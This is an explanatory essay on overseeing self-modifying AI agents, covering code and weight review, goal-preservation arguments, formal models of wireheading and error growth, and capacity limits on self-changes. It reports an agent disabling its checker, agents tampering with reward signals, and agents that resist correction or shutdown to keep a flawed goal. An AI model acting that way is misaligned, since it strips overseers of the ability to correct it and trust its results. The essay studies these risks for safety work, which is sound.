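Tests are written to catch faults that someone anticipated, so a person who reads a change may notice one that the tests miss. The Darwin Gödel Machine evaluates its changes without human intervention, but the researchers monitored the code and could trace every agent's ancestry in the archive.

A reviewer can check whether a short code change matches its description. The reviewer can also see whether it removes a permission check, opens a connection to an outside service, stores private data in a new place, or alters the records a test relies on. An ordinary program can flag every edit to logs, tests, permissions or backups so that the reviewer reads those first.

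Reading the code doesn't show how the language model will respond to it. A reviewer would probably have approved AFlow's workflow, for example, since generating three answers and picking one is a common way to improve accuracy. Review therefore works best alongside tests of the whole agent.

A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each change needs more than 13 hours to read 80 of them. Checking every pair for bad interactions, at five minutes a pair, would take another 263 hours. Reviewers will therefore judge most changes one at a time, and may approve 80 reasonable edits that add up to an agent they would have rejected. Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could make an agent's internal logic so complex that people find it hard to understand, oversee and control.

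A complete record of changes helps people trace a known fault, but reading it is a slow way to learn how the current agent works. A reviewer can instead compare the current version with the last one that someone reviewed as a whole. This comparison leaves out edits that were later reversed and lets the reviewer see interacting changes together. Limiting the number of changes between full reviews keeps each comparison short enough to read.

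Weights are much harder to review. When GPT-6 Astra repaired the small Qwen model, it changed 131,072 numbers, which no reviewer could judge by reading. According to Hindustan Times, a comprehensive understanding of the most advanced models is still a long way off. Some edits can be described briefly, such as adding 0.5 to one setting in every linear-attention layer. A reviewer can compare the old and new files to confirm that the edit made only that change. But the comparison won't show how the model now answers medical questions or requests for malicious software.

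When an agent trains itself, the reviewer can read the training data. The reviewer could then catch a password before the model learns it, preventing a leak like the one Irregular demonstrated. Reading the data is much less useful for preserving the model's refusals of harmful requests. Absolute-Zero became less safe even though its training data contained nothing openly harmful for a reviewer to find.

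According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the preprint on the 27-billion-parameter model that edited its own weights calls for a person to approve every self-made model. Since reviewers can't interpret the changed weights directly, they have to judge the model by its behaviour. They can ask who chose the tests, whether the tests cover all the services that will use the model, and how the results compare with those of the original weights.

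Such approvals may not keep up with the number of new models. The Rio Times reports that a session of self-editing takes a few hours on one graphics chip, so ten chips running continuously could finish dozens of sessions a day. Automatic tests would have to reject most of the resulting models before a person sees them, and a model that passes by exploiting flaws in the tests would be among the few that remain. According to Hindustan Times, some observers hope that AI systems will eventually inspect the insides of other models and catch misbehaviour early. So far, the evidence that this works is limited to simple faults in small models.

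## Whether the agent keeps its goals and its ability to learn

Tests and reviewers check a changed agent from outside. Some argue that a capable agent would avoid changing its goals even without these checks, because its present goals give it a reason to keep them. That would be reassuring if its goals are right, but an agent with wrong goals would have the same reason to keep them, which would be dangerous.

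### The argument for goal preservation

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Omohundro argues that self-improving systems will protect their goals from modification. An agent that chooses actions by their expected results must also judge changes to its goals, and it can only judge them by its current goals. For example, a robot whose only goal is to play chess would play less chess if it adopted checkers as a second goal, so it would count the change as a loss. *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) uses this example and predicts that the robot would also resist people who tried to make the change. Omohundro calls such a tendency a drive, meaning that it will be present unless designers explicitly counteract it, and expects it in almost all self-improving systems.

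Sometimes, however, an agent serves its current goal better by accepting a new one than by refusing. *Rational agents have universal drives* gives two examples: a very poor system that accepts payment to adopt the goal of promoting a marketer's products, and a defeated military system that gives up some of its goals to avoid destruction. Suppose the chess robot plays 1,000 games a month, would play 600 if it also cared about checkers, and expects a 50 percent chance of being shut down if it refuses the change. Refusing would yield an average of 500 games a month, so accepting serves its chess goal better.

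The argument needs several assumptions:

- The agent ranks outcomes consistently, so that a utility function, which gives each outcome a number, can represent its preferences.
- Its utility depends on what happens in the world and not on which goals it has.
- It foresees how a change to its goals would alter its later actions.
- It judges those later actions by its present goals.
- It chooses well enough not to pick a harmful change by mistake.

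### Agents that ignore or foresee their own changes

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues turned the argument into a mathematical model and showed what happens when the third or fourth assumption fails. In their model, each action combines a move in the world with a choice of the utility function or decision rule the agent will use at the next step. Each step yields a utility between 0 and 1. The agent multiplies utility one step later by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, utility two steps later by $\gamma^2$, and so on, so the largest possible total is $1/(1-\gamma)$.

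At step $t$, the agent picks the action with the highest value

$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma^{k-t}\, u(h_k)\right]$$

where $h_k$ is everything that has happened up to and including step $k$. The model has three kinds of agent, which differ in the utility function they put in place of $u$ and in how they predict their own later actions.

| Agent | Utility function that judges step $k$ | Predicted later actions | Main risk |
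|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | $u_{k+1}$, the one the agent has after that step | Those of the present decision rule | Abandons the original goal and may care only about survival |
| Ignorant | $u_t$, the present one | Those of the present decision rule | Damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | $u_t$, the present one | Those the changed agent will really take | Resists correction |

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that plays chess through a text interface. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, so the largest possible total is 10. Playing well earns 0.6 per step under the original goal. After the replacement, every position has the same utility, so the agent plays carelessly and earns 0.1 per step under the original goal. The agent can make a good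 move now and either keep its goal or replace it.

| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of replacing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ | $1 \times 10 = 10$ | Replace |
| Ignorant | $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ | $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ | Either |
| Realistic | $0.6 \times 10 = 6$ | $0.6 + 0.9 \times (0.1 \times 10) = 1.5$ | Keep |

The ignorant agent rates keeping and replacing its utility function equally because it expects to go on playing well either way. If it replaces the function, it actually gets 1.5 by its original goal, as the realistic agent would have predicted.

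The general results match the example. For a hedonistic agent, always choosing the utility function that returns 1 is an optimal strategy. This remains true if the agent correctly predicts its later actions, because the new utility function returns 1 for those too. An ignorant agent is indifferent between changes, so it may adopt a harmful one at any time. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal decision rule, every later version also acts optimally under the original utility function.

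The proof of the last result goes step by step. Suppose a realistic agent considers a successor that would act worse than its present decision rule in some situation that may arise. Making the same move without changing itself has a higher expected value under the original utility function, so the agent doesn't choose that successor. The same reasoning applies to the next version. Bill Hibbard had earlier shown only that some optimal strategy leaves the agent unmodified, which is also true of ignorant agents. Everitt and colleagues show that all optimal strategies for a realistic agent are safe in this sense.

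A realistic agent can still make useful changes, such as replacing a slow routine with a faster one. The Gödel machine also counts as realistic because it judges every rewrite by its current utility function. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent's own choices lead to, so a chess agent that never opens with a certain move could adopt a successor that plays badly after that opening.

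The result also doesn't prevent an agent from tampering with its evidence. If its utility is the reward reported by the chess program, a realistic agent may alter that program to report wins without changing its own utility function. The agent that disabled its checker in the Darwin Gödel Machine experiment did something similar, changing the records used to evaluate it but not the standard.

### Survival as the only remaining goal

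Once a hedonistic agent has made itself permanently satisfied, its only remaining task may be to keep anyone from restoring the old goal. Everitt and colleagues call this a survival agent and compare it to a computer virus, a very simple program of this kind that can already be hard to stop. In milder cases, the agent doesn't care whether people shut it down. The researchers leave open which conditions lead to which outcome.

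Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau reached a related conclusion in 2011 about agents that can control their own inputs. In their model, an agent has a "delusion box" that can replace what it observes with any input it chooses, and its surroundings can alter its code. A reward-seeking agent would use the box to give itself the maximum reward, and would then behave like an agent whose only task is to keep its code intact. A knowledge-seeking agent has no reason to use the box, because it learns nothing from inputs it writes itself.

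In a companion paper, Orseau and Ring asked whether an agent would turn itself into a much simpler program if its environment offered enough reward for doing so. An agent that values only reward can gain from this change, so it can keep its goal and still give up its intelligence.

### Small errors that grow

These results assume that the agent always picks the best action, which no real agent does. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) extended the model to agents with bounded rationality, whose choices or knowledge are slightly wrong. They found that errors in choosing actions can grow through self-modification, while errors in knowledge stay the same size.

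They call an agent an $\epsilon$-optimizer if the total discounted utility it can expect is at most $\epsilon$ below the best possible. Suppose such an agent changes itself repeatedly, and the version at step $t$ will lose $\delta$ compared with the best it could do from then on. Seen from the first step, that loss is worth only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$. The first version tolerates losses up to $\epsilon$, so the only limit on the later loss is

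$$\delta \leq \min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

The first term grows exponentially with $t$. The second is the most that an agent can lose at any time.

With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the agent starts within 1 percent of the maximum total of 10. Suppose each version hands over to the next, the first 44 act perfectly, and all the later ones earn nothing. Discounted to the first step, the total loss is $0.9^{44} \times 10 \approx 0.097$, which is within the permitted 0.1. The agent may therefore start this chain even though it ends in total failure.

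An agent that can't change itself keeps the same decision procedure, so the 1 percent limit applies again at every step. An agent that modifies itself loses this protection, because the limit applies only to the version it has replaced.

The limit also applies to an average over possible situations, so with the same numbers, a successor that fails completely in one situation out of a hundred is acceptable from the first step.

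Tětek and colleagues also limit how much utility an agent can lose through errors in its knowledge. If its utility function is wrong by up to $\epsilon$ per step, the agent loses at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. If its probabilities for the next observation are wrong by up to $\epsilon$, the loss is at most $2/(1-\gamma) - 2/(1-\gamma(1-\epsilon))$. The table applies these formulas with $\gamma = 0.9$ and an error of 1 percent of the relevant scale.

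| What is slightly wrong | Largest possible loss at the start | Largest possible loss later |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of actions | 1% | 10% after 22 steps, 100% after 44 |
| Utility function | 2% | 2% |
| Beliefs about the environment | 16.5% | 16.5% |

An agent that chooses perfectly but has mistaken knowledge uses that knowledge to judge every successor. It never picks one that looks worse by that measure, so its error carries over unchanged. If an agent has mistaken knowledge and also chooses imperfectly, its losses can again grow exponentially.

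An agent with the wrong discount factor can lose a lot of utility even though self-modification doesn't make its error grow. Suppose the correct factor is 0.99, so the maximum total utility is 100, but the agent uses 0.9. It can choose full utility for seven steps and none afterwards, or none for seven steps and full utility forever after. It chooses the first, because with a factor of 0.9 the first is worth 5.2 and the second 4.8. With the correct factor, the first is worth 6.8 and the second 93.2, so the agent loses about 93 percent of the utility it could have had.

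Tětek and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the agent can make any change at any time, nobody corrects it, and its errors may fall wherever they do the most damage. They don't claim that agents will decline this way in practice. If mistakes were random, many would partly cancel out. Someone who truly cared 100 times less about events 44 steps away would have no reason to object to this decline, but designers usually discount the future because planning far ahead is too hard to compute, and they still want the agent to work well later.

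Correction from outside limits the damage. If people restored the original version every ten steps, the loss in this example could not exceed $0.1/0.9^9 \approx 0.26$, or 2.6 percent of the maximum. This is another reason to compare the current agent with the original and not only with its parent. It is an open question whether an agent that knew about its own errors would be more reluctant to change itself. Tětek and colleagues point out that its reasoning about those errors would also contain errors.

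### Changes that outgrow the data

An agent can also keep its goal but lose the ability to learn. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) describes how this can happen when an agent keeps enlarging the set of models it can choose from. The agent does this because a larger set usually contains a model that fits its present data better.

The standard measure of the size of such a set is its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, often called its capacity. It is the largest number of examples that the models in the set can label in every possible way. For example, rules of the form "numbers above $k$ are positive" can label any single number as positive or negative, depending on $k$. But no such rule can label the smaller of two numbers positive and the larger negative, so the set's capacity is 1.

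If the capacity is at least as large as the number of examples, some model may fit the examples perfectly even if their labels are random. A perfect fit is then no evidence that the model has found a real pattern.

Wang and colleagues consider every set of models $H'$ that the agent could reach through changes that its utility function $u$ approves. They prove that the agent keeps a general guarantee of learning if and only if the capacities of these sets have a common limit:

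$$\sup_{H' \in \mathcal{H}_{\text{reach}}(u)} \text{VC}(H') < \infty$$

The guarantee means that a fixed number of examples is enough for the agent to get close to the best available model, whatever the source of the data. With a limit $K$, the gap between a model's error on $n$ examples and its true error is at most about $\sqrt{K/n}$, ignoring constants and a small term for the confidence level. Without such a limit, no fixed number of examples is enough for every source of data.

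They also prove that an agent can lose the guarantee through changes that each look like an improvement. The proof assumes that the utility function rewards both a better fit and greater capacity, and that the agent can always find a change that raises capacity by one without worsening its fit to the data. Every such change raises its utility, so the agent keeps accepting them and its capacity grows without limit.

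This is a strong assumption about utility, since few designers would reward capacity for its own sake. Wang and colleagues answer that an agent can exceed any limit even without such a reward, as long as nothing stops it from making changes that increase capacity. That is true, but it makes the result a warning about what may happen rather than a prediction.

A finite capacity limit isn't very informative by itself. An agent with 150 examples and a limit of a trillion meets the condition, but the guarantee is useless at that size. Large neural networks often generalise well even though their capacity far exceeds what the theory allows for, so losing the guarantee doesn't mean that learning fails. Wang and colleagues accept this for a single model but argue that the risk builds up over hundreds of changes.

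Shrinking an agent can also harm learning. The same paper shows that a change that limits the agent to a fixed number of memory states can make an easy problem unlearnable. An agent with only 1,000 memory states can distinguish at most 1,000 values of $k$ in the rule above, however many examples it sees.

### A limit on capacity

Wang and colleagues propose an acceptance rule called Two-Gate. It accepts a candidate only if

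$$\hat{R}_V(\text{new}) \leq \hat{R}_V(\text{old}) - (2\varepsilon_V + \tau) \quad \text{and} \quad \text{capacity} \leq K(m)$$

$\hat{R}_V$ is the error on a separate set of validation examples, $\varepsilon_V$ is the largest likely difference between that error and the true one, and $\tau$ is the smallest improvement worth having. Each of the two measurements may be off by up to $\varepsilon_V$, so a measured drop of at least $2\varepsilon_V + \tau$ means a real drop of at least $\tau$. They suggest making the capacity limit $K(m)$ proportional to $\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of training examples, so that four times as much data allows twice the capacity.

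The rule also limits how many changes the agent can make. If the agent's true error is 40 percent, the best model within the capacity limit has an error of 35 percent, and $\tau$ is 1 percentage point, it can accept at most five changes.

The first experiment used polynomial classifiers whose degree the agent could raise step by step to at most 30. The data consisted of 150 training examples, 60 validation examples and 1,000 test examples, with 35 percent of the labels flipped at random. An agent that accepted every increase in degree that didn't raise its training error ended with a test error of 0.409. Two-Gate accepted a few early changes, then stopped, and ended with a test error of 0.350. Because of the flipped labels, even a model that matched the true pattern exactly would be wrong about 35 percent of the time, so Two-Gate had little room to improve further.

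The experiment is good evidence that an agent shouldn't judge itself by its training error, but much weaker evidence that the capacity limit helps. The limit was 31. If capacity is the number of coefficients, a degree-30 polynomial in one variable has a capacity of 31, so the limit never excluded anything and the validation test accounts for the whole difference in results.

The guarantee didn't really apply either, because the researchers multiplied the formula for $\varepsilon_V$ by 0.10, which gives about 0.075. Without that factor, $\varepsilon_V$ would be about 0.75, and the rule would require an improvement of more than 150 percentage points. A rule strict enough for the guarantee to hold would therefore have accepted nothing, as with the Statistical Gödel Machine.

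In the second experiment, the set of models stayed fixed and the agent could only continue training. One version stopped when the sum of its training step sizes reached 2.5, and the other trained for all 50,000 steps. Stopping early kept the gap between training and test error small. But a barely trained model also has a small gap, so this result alone doesn't show which version made fewer mistakes.

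Applying the idea to agents built around language models requires a substitute for capacity. Wang and colleagues suggest counting the network's parameters, the documents the agent can search, or the functions in its tool library. They recommend one limit for the whole agent, because a small change to one part can greatly increase what another part can do. It is unknown how well these counts predict harm. Their theory concerns classifiers that learn from independent examples of one fixed kind of data, while an agent's users may keep giving it new kinds of work.

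### Whether today's agents have goals to preserve

The goal-preservation argument is about agents with a utility function, and current systems don't have an obvious one. A coding agent's task is in its prompt, its tendency to refuse harmful requests comes from its weights, and the evaluator that decides which versions to keep is often a separate program. None of these is a utility function that the agent checks before changing itself.

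One reply is that a utility function can describe an agent's behaviour even if no such function exists in its code. But Everitt and colleagues note that, when agents can't modify themselves, any behaviour is optimal for a utility function that assigns the highest value to exactly that behaviour. A description that fits every possible agent can't predict which changes a particular agent will refuse. The argument is useful only if a simpler goal, such as winning at chess, also predicts what the agent does in new situations.

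An improver that edits a harness to raise a coding score behaves more like the ignorant agent in the model. It doesn't predict how a change will affect untested behaviour, and Shao and colleagues measured large losses of safe behaviour of this kind. Improvers that better predict the effects of their own changes may be more like the realistic agent. They would then be less likely to damage their goals by accident, but might have more reason to resist correction.

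Goals can also conflict. A talk on Omohundro's website, Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), returns to the chess player that should also play checkers and has to decide how much weight to give each game. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to clarify such goals and turn them into a utility function, but clarifying a goal can change it. Suppose people want a coding agent to work quickly and keep its changes easy to review, without saying which matters more. One version might give speed 90 percent of the weight and another 10 percent. Both would be consistent, but they would do very different work, and the original instructions don't determine which has preserved the goal.

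The argument is one of several about instrumental goals, which are useful for achieving many different final goals. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is such a goal, but doubts that the claim predicts much, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by how much power they give. The argument about goal preservation may have the same weakness. If one candidate follows its instructions more reliably in coding but less reliably in handling private data, neither version clearly preserves the goal better.

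### When the goal is wrong

A realistic agent treats a correction by its designers like any other change that makes its present goal harder to achieve. Suppose a company rewards a coding agent for every bug report it closes. The agent closes 100 reports a week, but only 60 of the bugs are really fixed. The company wants to correct this by rewarding real fixes instead, after which the agent would close 70 reports a week and fix all 70 bugs. The correction would give the company 10 more real fixes a week, but the agent would close 30 fewer reports. Since its present goal is to close reports, it has a reason to prevent the correction.

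Everitt and colleagues recognise this problem and add that a realistic agent may also stop itself from learning. Some designs let an agent gradually learn what people want and adjust its utility function to match. If the agent judges the future by its current estimate of what people want, it counts later adjustments as losses and has an incentive to freeze the estimate. Similarly, trying unfamiliar actions to gain information usually lowers an agent's expected utility, so the agent may delete the code that makes it explore.

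The other kinds of agent don't solve the problem. A hedonistic agent would accept a new utility function that is easier to satisfy, but once it has made itself permanently satisfied, it may resist any attempt to restore the old one. An ignorant agent objects neither to being corrected nor to damaging itself. Threatening to shut down a realistic agent might make it accept a new goal, as in the example with the chess robot, but would also give it a reason to make the threat less credible.

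An agent that makes small mistakes in changing itself most needs outside correction, which keeps those mistakes from growing. Tětek and colleagues consider the problem of making very capable agents reliably accept correction far from solved. Until it is solved, designers can at least keep the evaluator, the installer and the stored copy of the original agent where the agent can't write to them. The agent may still have a reason to resist correction, but it can't do so simply by editing them.
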